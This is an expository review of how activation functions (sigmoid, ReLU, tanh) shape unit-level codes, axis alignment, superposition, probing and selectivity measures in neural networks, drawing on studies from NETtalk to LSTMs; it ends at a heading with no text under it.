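A unit's code may also change if training continues. In a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, units in the last hidden layer kept their codes as sampling from the posterior continued. Units in the first hidden layer switched codes, but the overall scheme stayed the same. *Coding Schemes in Non-Lazy Artificial Neural Networks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2025) reports the same pattern with three layers. The codes drifted in the lower layers of sigmoid networks, in every layer of linear networks and in no layer of ReLU networks. In the lower layers of a sigmoid network, a description of the groups would therefore stay valid longer than labels for individual units.

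### The training conditions behind the codes

The training differed from common practice in adding noise and in using a penalty on readout weights that grows with the dataset. To find out whether the noise was necessary, van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained smaller networks, with 100 units and 100 training inputs, on the same kind of task without noise. The sigmoid network reached the same coding scheme, and the fluctuations within each group disappeared. From some starting weights, a few units ended up with a different code.

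Noise mattered more for ReLU networks. Without it, the network still developed codes, but they involved more than three units for every set of starting weights tested. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think the network probably got stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change improves. The contrast between large groups of sigmoid units and a few ReLU units is therefore weaker when training without noise.

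The codes appeared with and without noise, so the researchers concluded that the dataset-dependent penalty seems to be crucial. They suggested that earlier researchers had not observed these codes because the penalty is rarely used in practice. A sigmoid network trained with standard weight decay may not develop such orderly groups, and its units could then be considerably harder to read.

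## When features line up with single units

A feature is axis-aligned if its direction in activation space coincides with the axis of a single unit, so changing the feature changes only that unit. The codes that van Meegen and Sompolinsky found in sigmoid networks are axis-aligned, and rotating the activations would hide them. Whether training produces axis-aligned features may depend on the activation function's ceiling, whether its outputs can be negative, what the training penalises, and how many features the layer has to represent.

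### Two features in a two-unit layer

Each input to a layer can be plotted as a point, with the first unit's output on the horizontal axis and the second unit's on the vertical axis. In this example, the layer represents two independent features, A and B, each present in half of all inputs. In an aligned layer, A moves the point one step to the right and B moves it one step up, so the four combinations form the corners of an upright square. Rotating the square 45 degrees anticlockwise around the origin leaves it standing on one corner.

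| Features present | Aligned layer | Rotated layer | Rotated layer, first unit raised by 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.71, 0 |
| A | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41, 0.71 |
| B | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0.71, 1.41 |

A linear readout can still recover A by adding the two outputs of the rotated layer and dividing by √2, so the next layer loses no information. But in two of the four combinations of A and B, the output of a single unit doesn't show whether A is present. The first rotated unit outputs 0 both when the features are absent and when they are both present, and the second outputs 0.71 for A alone and for B alone.

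### Why unit axes matter to a network

In a network without activation functions, the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of a hidden layer and leave the output unchanged, so the network's structure does not favour the unit axes. An activation function that acts on each unit separately changes this. For example, two tanh units with preactivations of (2, 0) have outputs of (0.96, 0). Rotating the preactivations by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) and outputs of (0.89, 0.89), which have a length of 1.26 instead of 0.96. Because tanh affects the two directions differently, training may favour one over the other.

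Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function sets the directions that representations follow. He trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits and colour photographs, but applied the activation function along a chosen set of directions that mostly differed from the unit axes. He then swept a cone through a full circle in the plane of two chosen directions and recorded the share of activation vectors inside it. In the main test, a vector counted as inside if it lay within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre (a cosine of at least 0.9). If activations gather around the chosen directions, the share rises and falls as the cone passes them.

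One digit network had 24 units and applied tanh along 48 directions. The share rose and fell in step with these directions only after training. In a network with 10 units and 20 chosen directions, Bird repeated the sweep with random directions and with the unit axes, but only the chosen directions produced a clear pattern. The encoder had no activation function before the layer he examined, so the limits of tanh could not have directly pushed the activations into this pattern. Training must have produced it by changing the weights.

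Bird's comparison is good evidence that features align with units because the activation function is applied to each unit separately. It also shows that alignment does not require non-negative outputs or a penalty on activity, since tanh outputs can be negative and Bird used no regularisation. But the comparison changed only the directions along which tanh acted, not the shape of its curve, so it does not show whether saturation strengthens or weakens alignment.

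Activations can also cluster around a direction that has no clear meaning, so Bird looked at individual classes in a larger autoencoder for photographs. Activations for ships and aeroplanes lay at the negative end of one direction and those for frogs, horses and deer at the positive end, which he read as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. Another direction seemed to respond to vehicles, and a third to eyes. He picked these examples by hand and called the interpretations subjective. Some other directions showed no such differences between classes.

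### Non-negative outputs and a cost on activity

In the rotated layer, the first unit must output −0.71 when only B is present, but sigmoid and ReLU units cannot output negative values. Adding 0.71 to the first unit's output for every input, as in the last column of the table, removes the negative value but makes the layer more active.

Suppose training penalises the sum of the squared outputs. With all four combinations equally common, the average penalty is 1 for the aligned layer and also 1 for the rotated layer, because rotation does not change the length of a vector. For the raised layer, it is 1.5. For any rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, followed by the smallest shift that removes negative outputs, the average penalty is

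1 + ½ sin 2θ

This equals 1 only at 0 and 90 degrees, where each unit again follows a single feature. At 90 degrees, one unit is on for A and the other is on when B is absent. The penalty favours the unit axes if outputs cannot be negative, but is the same for every rotation if they can.

The argument extends to larger layers. To keep two patterns of activity from interfering, a network can place them at right angles, so that their dot product is zero:

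x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₘyₘ = 0

Two activation patterns are at right angles when their dot product is zero. If no unit has a negative output, no term in the dot product is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. No unit can then be active in both patterns. Tanh units can avoid this restriction because their outputs can be negative, which lets positive and negative terms cancel. For example, the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) are at right angles, although each uses both units.

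This predicts a separate group of units for each feature rather than a single unit, because one pattern can still involve many units. The prediction also depends on the activity penalty. Without it, units could rest at a positive level and their outputs could vary in both directions around that level, much like those of tanh units.

By this argument, a sigmoid layer with a penalty on activity should tend towards alignment despite the upper bound on its activations. A unit with a preactivation of zero adds 0.25 to the sum of squares in a sigmoid network, but nothing in an otherwise identical tanh network. The penalty therefore pushes sigmoid units towards the flat lower end of their curve and tanh units towards the middle of theirs.

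### Groups of units in multitask networks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) provide evidence for the argument in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained recurrent networks on 15 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it during a delay and responds in the same direction. In the "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction. Other tasks require it to compare two stimuli or decide whether they belong to the same category. The researchers tested 48 combinations of activation function, architecture and other settings, with three networks for each.

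They divided every task into periods with constant inputs, such as stimulus, memory and response. For each unit and each period, they measured how much the unit's output varied across stimuli, then divided by the unit's largest variance in any period. The result is a matrix with a row for each task period and a column for each unit. An entry near zero means the unit's output hardly varies across stimuli in that period. The researchers defined the sparsity of the matrix as the share of entries below 15% of the maximum.

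Networks with non-negative activation functions had sparse matrices, unlike tanh networks. In the networks with sparse matrices, groups of units varied strongly during task periods that required similar computations and little during the others. For example, one group was active during memory periods and another during responses that followed a delay.

Tanh networks nevertheless organised the tasks in a similar way. Driscoll and colleagues correlated every pair of rows. If two task periods use the same directions in activation space to the same extent, each unit's variance is similar in both periods, so the rows correlate whether or not the directions follow the unit axes. The correlations showed much the same groups of related task periods in tanh networks as in the others. They concluded that tanh networks had the clusters, but not aligned with units. All their networks had a penalty on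 squared activity, and they attributed the difference to the combination of this penalty with non-negative outputs.

The paper most often studies the softplus unit, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU whose slope is the sigmoid function. Like a sigmoid's, its output is always above zero, so sparse matrices do not require units that switch off completely. But softplus has no ceiling, so its results cannot show whether a ceiling would interfere with alignment.

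#### Removing groups of units

A sparse matrix shows which units vary but not which are necessary. Driscoll and colleagues tested which units were necessary in a 128-unit softplus network by setting the outputs of whole groups to zero throughout a trial. They examined six such lesions.

Removing the group associated with delayed responses harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. In the ordinary and "anti" memory tasks, activity hardly changed during the stimulus period, but during the response period the network could no longer turn its stored direction into an output. Removing the group for "anti" stimuli barely changed activity in the ordinary tasks. The other lesions targeted the groups for the two input channels, memory for categories, and memory for exact directions.

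The results show that these groups can have separate functions, at least in this network. The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, because the clustering method produced a tree and the researchers had to choose where to cut it. For each of the two kinds of memory, they removed two neighbouring groups together. They made all six lesions in a single softplus network, so the results provide no comparison with tanh. If each computation in a tanh network involved a rotated combination of many units, removing a few units would probably not isolate one computation in the same way, but the experiments did not test this.

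### Rectified tanh

Comparing tanh with softplus changes two properties at once, because tanh outputs can be negative and also have a ceiling. Rectified tanh separates the two:

f(z) = max(tanh(z), 0)

Rectified tanh has outputs between 0 and 1, so it is non-negative like ReLU but levels off for large inputs like tanh. Networks that use it should resemble ReLU networks if the sign of the outputs determines whether features align with single units, and tanh networks if the upper limit does.

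Driscoll and colleagues describe the matrices of non-negative networks as sparse. Their activation functions included rectified tanh, but they do not discuss it separately. The earlier study whose tasks and methods they adapted gives a more direct answer, which suggests the opposite.

That study trained 256 recurrent networks on 20 tasks, covering every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of choosing the starting weights, four penalties on weights and four penalties on activity. It grouped the units of each successful network by the tasks in which their outputs varied, using the number of groups, between 2 and 30, that separated the units most cleanly.

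| Activation function | Can be negative | Has a ceiling | Typical number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, ReLU | No | No | More than 5 in over 80% of networks |
| Rectified tanh | No | Yes | 2, the minimum, in about 80% of networks |
| Tanh | Yes | Yes | 2, the minimum, in about 80% of networks |

Rectified tanh behaved like tanh, not like ReLU. The activity penalty also affected the number of groups much less than the activation function did, although some networks had no such penalty. Both results are evidence against the idea that non-negative outputs and an activity penalty are enough to produce specialised groups. They fit better with the results for clipped ReLU, which also has non-negative outputs but behaved like tanh.

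This evidence is not decisive. None of the plain recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the figures for both functions come only from networks with GRU-style gates, which can control the flow of information in other ways. The two studies also used different measures. The number of groups depends on how cleanly the units divide, while sparsity depends on how many entries in the matrix are small. A network could have a sparse matrix but few clear groups if its units each take part in a few tasks, in many different combinations.

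The earlier study also compared units directly across pairs of tasks. If V(A) and V(B) are the variances of a unit's output in tasks A and B, the measure is

(V(A) − V(B)) / (V(A) + V(B))

A unit's preference between two tasks can be measured by comparing how much its activity varies in each. The measure is close to 1 if the unit varies only in task A, close to −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. For two tasks that required attention to different inputs, a softplus network had three sets of units, with values near −1, 0 and 1. Removing all the units at one end of this scale made the network fail one task without impairing the other. In gated tanh networks, the values for most pairs of tasks formed a single narrow peak, because the units varied to a similar extent in both tasks.

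As a control, the researchers randomly rotated the activities and recalculated the measure. The distributions changed clearly, which confirms that the specialisation belonged to the units and not just to the geometry of the layer.

Even a non-saturating, non-negative activation function does not guarantee specialised units. In a further experiment, the researchers trained ReLU networks on tasks one after another. With ordinary training, the same two tasks again produced units specialised for one or the other. When a continual-learning method protected the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, most units took part in both. The activation function was the same, so the difference came from the training method.

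### Two ways to ignore a stimulus

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) directly compared sigmoid, ReLU and tanh units. They trained recurrent networks of 100 units with each activation function, with or without the constraint of Dale's law, which requires a unit's outgoing connections to be all excitatory or all inhibitory. They trained 100 networks for each of the six resulting architectures and used the best 50 of each in their main analyses.

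In the first of three tasks, the network receives a motion signal and a colour signal, each pointing left or right. A context signal shows which of the two matters, and the network has to ignore the other.

In one of several comparisons, the researchers aligned the whole-layer activity of each pair of networks as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference. Tanh networks still grouped well apart from sigmoid and ReLU networks. The alignment would have removed any difference caused by rotation alone, so in this task at least, the tanh solution is not simply a rotated version of the ReLU solution.

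Single units also differed between the architectures. Tolmachev and Engel described each unit by its responses over all trials and plotted the units along the two directions that captured the most variation. Sigmoid and ReLU units formed a cross with continuous arms, while most tanh units lay in a large central cluster with a few far outside it. Some of these differences were already present with random weights, and training increased them.

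The sigmoid has the ceiling of tanh and the non-negative outputs of ReLU, and in this task it behaved more like ReLU. Training penalised squared activity in all six architectures, so the result agrees with the argument about non-negative outputs and cost. The networks used an unusually steep sigmoid, however:

f(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7.5z))

A unit with this function is much easier to switch off than one with the standard sigmoid, because its output falls below 0.05 at a preactivation of −0.39, compared with −2.94 for the standard sigmoid. The similarity to ReLU may therefore not extend to networks with the standard sigmoid.

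#### The tanh circuit

Tolmachev and Engel fitted an eight-node recurrent circuit to each of the ten best networks of every architecture to find out how the networks ignored the irrelevant signal. Each circuit had to reproduce its network's activity and outputs. A node in the circuit stands for a pattern of activity across the network, not a single unit.

In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context node inhibits the nodes that carry the irrelevant signal, so they stay near zero. In the tanh circuit, the context node instead pushes the nodes for the irrelevant signal to the upper flat end of the curve and those for the relevant signal to the lower flat end. Before the stimulus arrives, their contributions to the output cancel. Stimuli only push the preactivations up, so the relevant nodes move into the steep part of the curve while the outputs of the irrelevant nodes barely change.

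The following example uses a stimulus that raises both preactivations by 3.

| Tanh node | Before the stimulus | During the stimulus | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | z = −3, output −0.995 | z = 0, output 0 | 0.995 |
| Irrelevant | z = 3, output 0.995 | z = 6, output 0.99999 | 0.005 |

A stronger irrelevant stimulus could not raise the second node's output above 1, so it would have practically no effect. Inhibition in a ReLU circuit offers less protection. If the context lowers a node's preactivation by 4, a stimulus of 3 leaves its output at zero, but a stimulus of 6 raises it to 2.

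When Tolmachev and Engel presented irrelevant signals stronger than any in training, the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks shifted towards those signals, while the choices of tanh networks did not. The circuits predicted this behaviour, although the researchers had not used it to fit them.

In the tanh circuit, a high output is also an unreliable sign that a feature is present or important. When the network is ignoring colour, a colour node stays close to 1 whatever the colour signal does. Saturation does hide information in this case, because the node's output no longer shows which colour stimulus the network received. In the ReLU circuit, a node that the network is ignoring is usually close to zero, which is easier to interpret.

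#### Two other tasks

In a second task, the network had to respond if an input was above 0.5 and stay silent if it was below. In a third, it had to remember a briefly presented number and reproduce it after a delay. Tanh networks again differed from the others on every measure, but it was less clear which networks the sigmoid ones resembled. Tolmachev and Engel report in their results that sigmoid networks were consistently closer to ReLU than to tanh networks, but write in their discussion that the sigmoid solutions were often as distinct from the ReLU solutions as from the tanh ones. They conclude that the similarity between activation functions depends on the task.

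Two-sided saturation can make features easier to align with single units. Tolmachev and Engel give the example of a network that has to store three independent bits, each set to +1 or −1 by a brief pulse and held until the next pulse. Three tanh units can do this, one for each bit, so an observer could read each bit from a single unit. A tanh unit that feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 2 settles where h = tanh(2h), which has stable solutions at about 0.96 and −0.96. The flat ends of the curve keep the output at either value.

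A single ReLU unit cannot hold two stable states. If its feedback weight is below 1, its activity dies away, and if the weight is above 1, its activity grows without limit once that activity is large enough. A ReLU network therefore needs several units to store each bit. The advantage of non-negative units depends on what the network has to represent.

### More features than units

Features can also fail to line up with units because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features cannot each have a unit to themselves. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, and at least some units must help represent several features, which may make those units polysemantic.

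The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden unit. Let the hidden unit have no activation function and output h = x₁ − x₂, and let ReLU act on the two outputs of the network:

x₁′ = max(0, h) and x₂′ = max(0, −h)

If only one feature is present, the network reproduces it exactly and returns zero for the other. The value of h is positive when that feature is x₁ and negative when it is x₂. Errors occur only when both features are present. For example, if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, h is 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

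The network could instead use the hidden unit only for x₁ and always return the average value of x₂. Which solution is better depends on how often the features occur. The table shows the expected sum of squared errors if each feature is absent with the given probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

| Probability that a feature is absent | Both features share the unit | The unit represents only x₁ |
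|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.031 |

Sharing one hidden unit between two features is worse when both are always present and about nine times better when each is absent from 90% of inputs. Rare features seldom occur together, so a network benefits from representing more of them despite occasional errors. The calculation doesn't involve saturation, yet the hidden unit is still ambiguous. Its sign would distinguish the two features here, but no rule this simple works when many features overlap.

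#### Activation functions in toy autoencoders

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a student project at MIT from 2023, trained small autoencoders of this kind with six activation functions. The main experiment compressed ten features into five hidden units, and another compressed two features into one. The models had the form

h = Wx and x′ = f(Wᵀh + b)

where f is the activation function. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. Some features counted for more than others in the error.

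ReLU models mostly used each hidden unit for one important feature when all features were common. When features were rare, the models used superposition, often by assigning two features to opposite directions. Sigmoid models mixed features in every hidden unit as soon as the features were sometimes absent. Tanh models showed almost no superposition and behaved much like models without an activation function, representing only the most important features.

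The sigmoid result does not show whether saturation makes hidden units hard to read, because the experiment applies f to the reconstructed outputs. The hidden units are linear, and their values have no upper limit.

The hidden layer in these models has no preferred axes. Rotating it replaces W with RW, where R is the rotation, and Wᵀh becomes WᵀRᵀRWx. Since RᵀR leaves every vector unchanged, this equals WᵀWx, and the model's output is the same for every f. With more than one hidden unit, an arrangement with one feature per unit therefore has the same error as a rotated version of it. The products in WᵀW show how far the directions of the features overlap, so the experiment can measure superposition but not axis alignment.

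The project suggests another explanation for the contrast between sigmoid and tanh. The targets lay between 0 and 1, which matches the sigmoid's range, while half of tanh's range was useless. The exact equivalence between sigmoid and tanh networks does not apply here, because it requires a following layer to rescale the outputs, and in these models the activation function is the last step.

The lower end of the curve also matters. When a feature is absent, its target is 0, and the model has to suppress interference from the other features. ReLU turns negative interference into exactly 0. A sigmoid can squeeze it close to 0 if the preactivation is negative enough. Tanh passes it on almost unchanged, turning −0.5 into −0.46, so sharing a hidden unit causes errors even when only one feature is present. The flat lower end of ReLU and the sigmoid makes superposition possible in these models. The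 tanh result might change if the targets ranged from −1 to 1.

The ReLU results are the most useful part of the experiment because they show superposition in units whose output has no upper limit. They also show how superposition differs from the rotated features in tanh networks. If a layer has no more features than units, some rotation may bring each feature back to its own axis. The project's largest experiment had 200 features in 20 hidden units, so no rotation could give every feature its own axis. Methods such as sparse autoencoders therefore look for more directions than the layer has units.

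## What probing finds in saturating networks

An observer can look for a feature in the output of a single unit or in the outputs of a whole layer. Reading a single unit usually means listing the inputs that activate it most or measuring its selectivity. Reading a whole layer usually means training a linear probe, which predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of all the activations:

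p = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ + c

The network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns v and c from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property, the probe predicts "yes" when p is above zero.

### Why a probe can succeed where single units fail

Suppose a property is present in half of all inputs and raises the average output of every unit in a layer by 0.2 standard deviations. If the rest of each unit's variation is Gaussian and independent of the other units, the summed output of m units differs on average by 0.2√m standard deviations between inputs with the property and inputs without it.

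| Units read together | Separation in standard deviations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 25 | 1 | 69% |
| 100 | 2 | 84% |
| 400 | 4 | 98% |

No single unit does much better than chance, but the layer as a whole almost always gives the correct answer. Combining units helps much less when they are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, 400 units give the correct answer only 62% of the time.

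A probe can also cancel interference from other features. In the rotated two-unit layer described earlier, neither unit alone shows whether feature A is present, but the sum of the two does.

Saturation hinders a probe less than a human observer. A sigmoid unit's outputs for preactivations of 4 and 8 differ by less than 0.02, which is hard to see on most plots. A probe with a weight of 50 on that unit scales the difference to 0.88.

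### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe's success is hard to interpret because the next layer may weight the neurons quite differently from the probe. Suppose the next layer receives only the sum h₁ + h₂, and a property raises h₁ by 0.2 and lowers h₂ by 0.2. A probe that computes h₁ − h₂ detects the property, but the two changes cancel in the sum, so the property has no effect on the network's output. Antverg and Belinkov found this gap between encoded and used information in multilingual BERT.

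A probe with many weights can also fit random labels. In a layer of 1,000 units, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 1,001 inputs perfectly, so its accuracy is informative only on inputs it wasn't trained on.

Another risk of nonlinear probes is that they can compute a feature that the layer doesn't. If a layer has one unit for A and another for B, a linear probe can't detect whether exactly one of the two is present. A small neural network can, but it can do this by combining A and B itself, so its success wouldn't show that the layer had combined them.

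### NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) compared single units with whole-layer patterns in NETtalk, a sigmoid network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. NETtalk takes seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one of which is on. These 203 inputs feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units for stress and for features of the sound, such as voicing.

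Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network to 95% accuracy on the 1,000 most common English words and then examined its hidden layer. On average, about 16 of the 80 hidden units (20%) were highly active for a given input, and most of the others had little or no activation. They could describe a few units unequivocally, including one that responded only to vowels, but most units took part in more than one regularity.

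The layer was not densely active even though training had no penalty on activity, which is evidence against the first step of the claim about saturating networks. Most of its units were still hard to summarize, so single units can be difficult to read even without dense activity.

The researchers studied the layer as a whole by averaging its activations for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter "c" pronounced as in "cat". They then grouped the averages by distance. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with completely different weights but almost the same groupings. The researchers could not find units with the same function in different networks.

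Rotating the layer doesn't change the distances between activation vectors, just as it doesn't change the similarity matrices discussed earlier. The clusters show that the hidden layer separates vowels from consonants, but not how many units it uses to do so. At least some of this distinction was readable from a single unit, the vowel unit.

NETtalk also shows why a probe needs a baseline. A version with no hidden units, in which the letters connect directly to the outputs, reached 82% accuracy on the same 1,000 words. A linear probe that recovered the sounds from a hidden layer with 82% accuracy would therefore do no better than one applied directly to the letters.

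#### Damage to the weights

In another test, the researchers added a random number to every weight of a highly trained network. Numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect, and larger ones reduced accuracy gradually. When retrained after damage with numbers between −1.2 and 1.2, a network improved much faster than it had from the same level of accuracy during its original training.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that no single unit or connection was essential, although their test changed the weights at random and did not remove any units. Their figures make the conclusion plausible for a typical unit. The weights had an average size of 0.8, so removing one fully active hidden unit would typically change an output unit's preactivation by 0.8. With 16 active hidden units, the random weight changes, which were harmless, would shift that preactivation by about 1.2. A unit with weights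 close to 2, the top of the usual range, could matter more.

### Counting local codes

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) measured how often single units become class detectors. They used artificial inputs to control what the members of a class had in common. The standard dataset had 500 inputs of 500 bits each, divided equally into ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits, which were all 1 for its members. A random third of the other 450 bits were also 1. Most networks had one hidden layer of sigmoid units, and all of them learned to classify every input correctly.

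Their measure of a unit's selectivity for class A is

min[ min(A) − max(not A), max(A) − min(not A) ]

where A stands for the unit's activations for that class and "not A" for its activations for all other inputs. Suppose a unit's activations lie between 0.7 and 0.9 for class A and between 0.1 and 0.5 for the rest. The two terms are 0.2 and 0.8, so the selectivity is 0.2, which is the gap between the two groups. A unit counted as a local code if its selectivity was above 0.05. This is a strict test, because a single misplaced input is enough to fail it.

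Local codes usually made up between 0% and 10% of the hidden units. They were most numerous in layers of 1,000 units and made up the largest share in layers of 500.

The clean separation of classes in these units must come from training. If a unit's activations were in random order, the probability that the 50 members of a given class would all have the highest activations is less than 10⁻⁶⁹. This understates the probability for an untrained unit, because members of a class share a block of bits and so tend to produce similar activations even before training. But if the incoming weights are random with standard deviation s, the average preactivations of two classes typically differ by about 7s, while inputs within a class vary with a standard deviation of 10s, so the classes overlap heavily.

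#### What raises or lowers the number

More local codes appeared when the shared block was easier to detect. In the standard dataset, two inputs from the same class differ in 200 bits on average, and two from different classes differ in about 244. When only a ninth of the random bits were 1, these averages were 89 and 168, and Gale and colleagues found many more local codes. When they switched off random bits within the shared blocks, the number of local codes fell, reaching zero once about 40% of each block was off. Fewer examples per class also produced more local codes.

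Replacing the sigmoid with ReLU added only a few local codes, so the sigmoid's ceiling did little to prevent them in this task. Gale and colleagues suggested that the increase might come from ReLU networks training faster, since every network stopped training after 45,000 passes through the data. But they also found that the number of selective units stopped changing once a network reached 100% accuracy, which fits poorly with this explanation.

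The output code mattered much more. In the standard networks, the target for each class was a distributed code of 50 bits, half of them 1. When the output layer instead had one unit per class (one-hot coding), very few local codes remained in the hidden layer. The researchers inferred that a network benefits from a few local units but doesn't need to create them if the output layer already has them. They expected to find few local codes in the last hidden layer of deep classifiers. However, van Meegen and Sompolinsky found clear class codes in the last hidden layer of sigmoid networks with one output per class, so this expectation does not hold under every training method.

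Dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, had the largest effect.

| Dropout | Mean number of local codes | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

Gale and colleagues argued that local codes protect against the noise from dropout. With 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its units at every step, while a code with one unit per class is intact for that class 80% of the time. Extra copies make it more likely that at least one survives. If 74 local codes are shared equally among ten classes, each class has about seven, and 90% dropout switches off all seven in 48% of steps, compared with 81% for two copies. But practitioners seldom use more than 50% dropout, and up to that level the number of local codes hardly changed.

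### Units that switch off for one class

Some of the local codes were "selectively off", meaning the unit had a low output for one class and higher outputs for all the others. Such a unit identifies its class as reliably as one that switches on for it. But someone who looked at the inputs that activated it most would see a mixture of the other nine classes and might conclude that the unit had no clear meaning.

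The 1-1-0 units in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's three-class networks are also off units, because they are off only for class C.

Gale and colleagues noted that artificial units, unlike biological neurons, need no extra energy to be active. With ten equally common classes, a unit that turns off for only one class is active for 90% of inputs, so a penalty on activity would discourage such units.

Their printed formula doesn't work for off units. If a unit's activations lie between 0.1 and 0.2 for class A and between 0.4 and 0.9 for the rest, the gap is 0.2, but the formula gives −0.8. It gives −1 for a unit whose activations range from 0 to 1 both for class A and for the rest, so a large negative score doesn't mean that a unit is selectively off. The threshold of 0.05, taken literally, excludes every off unit. A simple correction is to also calculate min(not A) − max(A) and use the larger of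 the two gaps.

### How selectivity measures disagree

Martin's doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (University of Bristol, 2021), compares four measures of selectivity on 9,547 units from 78 networks. It tests "on" and "off" units separately. Each network had learned to classify iris flowers from four measurements, handwritten digits (MNIST), or small images of clothing (Fashion).

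| Measure | Score for class A |
|---|---|
| Gap | min(A) − max(not A), or 0 if the activations overlap |
| Relative mean | (mean of A − mean of the rest) / (mean of A + mean of the rest) |
| Precision | Share of the most active inputs that belong to A, counting as many inputs as A contains |
| Informedness | Share of A above a threshold plus share of the rest below it, minus 1, at the best threshold |

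A unit receives the score of its highest-scoring class. These scores can differ enormously for the same unit.

| Unit | Gap | Relative mean | Precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, high for one iris species and low for the others | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReLU, above zero for a single digit image | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | below 0.01 |
| Sigmoid, at 0 for one type of clothing and at 1 for all others | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
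| The same clothing unit, tested for being off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU unit in the second row responds to only one of roughly a thousand images of its digit. Its relative mean is still 1, because its average activation for every other digit is exactly zero. Its precision is also 1, because precision counts only active inputs when there are fewer active inputs than images in the class. Its informedness is close to zero, because almost all images of that digit fall below the threshold. Relative mean and precision can therefore make sparse ReLU units look much more selective than they are.

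The clothing unit shows the opposite error. It is completely saturated and separates one class from all the others perfectly, which no other unit in the thesis does. Yet all four measures rate it as almost unselective when only high activations are counted. Measured by informedness, 35% of all units were better described by the class for which they were off, but most of these had low selectivity in either direction, and including them raised the average informedness by only 0.02.

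On the harder tasks, few units completely separated one class from the others. Among units tested for being on, 2,800 of 4,194 did so in the iris networks, compared with 6 of 3,529 in the digit networks and 6 of 1,824 in the clothing networks.

#### Sigmoid and ReLU units compared

On all four measures, networks with one hidden layer had higher average selectivity with ReLU than with sigmoid units.

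| Activation function | Gap | Relative mean | Precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| ReLU | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears that saturating units are less readable. The differences in relative mean and precision are hard to interpret because both measures overrate sparse units, and ReLU units are more often sparse than saturating units.

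The mix of tasks also skews the comparison. Martin excluded networks that had failed to learn, which left 32 sigmoid networks and 19 ReLU networks. Each group included 12 networks trained on the iris data, an easy task on which selectivity was highest. These networks therefore make up 63% of the ReLU group but only 38% of the sigmoid group. Given the average informedness for each task, this mix alone would produce scores of about 0.77 for sigmoid and 0.85 for ReLU. The actual difference is smaller, so by informedness, the measure Martin considers most reliable, the thesis offers little evidence that sigmoid units are less selective.

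### Readable cells in LSTMs

Class selectivity suits classifiers, but a recurrent network may represent properties that change from step to step. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel source code. They then coloured the text by the value of one memory cell at a time.

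Several cells followed recognisable patterns. One tracked the position in a line, starting high and falling slowly until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or in the brackets after an "if" statement. Another became stronger as the code was indented further. A quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, even though training passed error signals back through only 100.

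Saturated forget gates can help a cell hold a value this long. With no new input, a gate at 0.99 would leave 10% of the original value after 230 steps, while a gate at 0.999 would leave 79%. Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as saturated when its output was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time. Gates in the first layer were rarely saturated.

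The paper does not give the share of readable cells. In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy put it at about 5% and said a large portion of cells did nothing interpretable. He described the hidden state as "largely distributed" and his own readings of individual cells as "slightly hand-wavy". He estimated the figure informally by looking at coloured text. A cell that tracks something an observer has not thought of would count as unreadable, and a cell that matches a pattern in a few passages might behave differently elsewhere.

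The LSTM results are also weaker evidence about saturation than they might seem, because the researchers displayed tanh(c), and the cell state c itself does not saturate. Other researchers later found LSTM units that track the sentiment of a review or the grammatical number of a noun, and the same caution applies to them.

### Probing networks that do arithmetic

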